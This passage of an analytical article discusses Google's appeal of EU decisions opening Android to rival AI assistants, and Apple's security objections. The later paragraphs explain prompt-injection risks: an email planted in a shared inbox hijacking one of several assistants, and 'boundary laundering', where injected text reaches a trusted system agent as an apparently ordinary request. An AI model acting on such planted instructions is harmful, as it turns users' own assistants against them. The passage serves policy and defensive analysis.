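Google has appealed the Commission's decisions to the General Court of the European Union. Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said they would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* (2026). Google's detailed arguments are not yet public, but the law firm Macfarlanes expects them to include the claim that system-level access for outside assistants could create security holes, let in malware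 and leak data. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) adds that Google has asked the court for a temporary suspension, reportedly only of a separate duty to share search data. If so, the Android deadlines stand while the case proceeds.

In May, Apple made a fuller version of the security argument against the draft. It said the measures would open sensitive functions to an unlimited number of apps, prevent Google from vetting them properly and leave users with little protection except consent screens. It argued that people can't meaningfully manage overlapping permissions from several assistants. Apple has a stake in the outcome. The decision doesn't bind the company, but it used the same document to oppose any attempt to apply such measures to the iPhone.

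The final decision partly addresses this complaint by adding the certification scheme. The change was surprising, according to a Wolters Kluwer commentary, because in a 2025 decision about Apple the Commission had insisted that a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits from access. The commentary suggests that the Commission may now see AI agents as riskier than the headphones and other connected devices at issue in that case. One drawback, it adds, is that Google will help decide which rivals can match Gemini, because the five features open to certification are the ones a competitor needs most.

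Apple's point about consent screens is strong. A user who agrees to use an assistant has not agreed to each thing it later does, and people approve many requests they should refuse. More assistants would also give an attacker more chances. If a user has three that read the same inbox, a planted email needs to work on only one of them.

The best-documented hand-offs on a phone all went through Gemini, so keeping other assistants out did not prevent them. This weakens the argument that rivals would make Android less safe, which assumes that Gemini's exclusive access has protected users. Google's public statement offers no evidence on whether a rival would resist planted text better or worse than Gemini does. Much will depend on the certification terms that Google drafts, and on whether Gemini itself would meet them.

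Apple also proposed giving rival assistants no direct access to other apps. They would instead send their requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would carry out those it judged to be authorised. This would provide the independent check that was missing in the attack on the shutters. It would also create another opening for the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues described, in which planted text reaches the next agent as a trusted instruction. If a stranger's email had misled the assistant, the system's agent would receive what looked like an ordinary request to start a video call. To judge that request, the agent would need a record of what the user had asked for that did not come from the assistant. An operating system that handles the microphone and the keyboard could keep that record itself.
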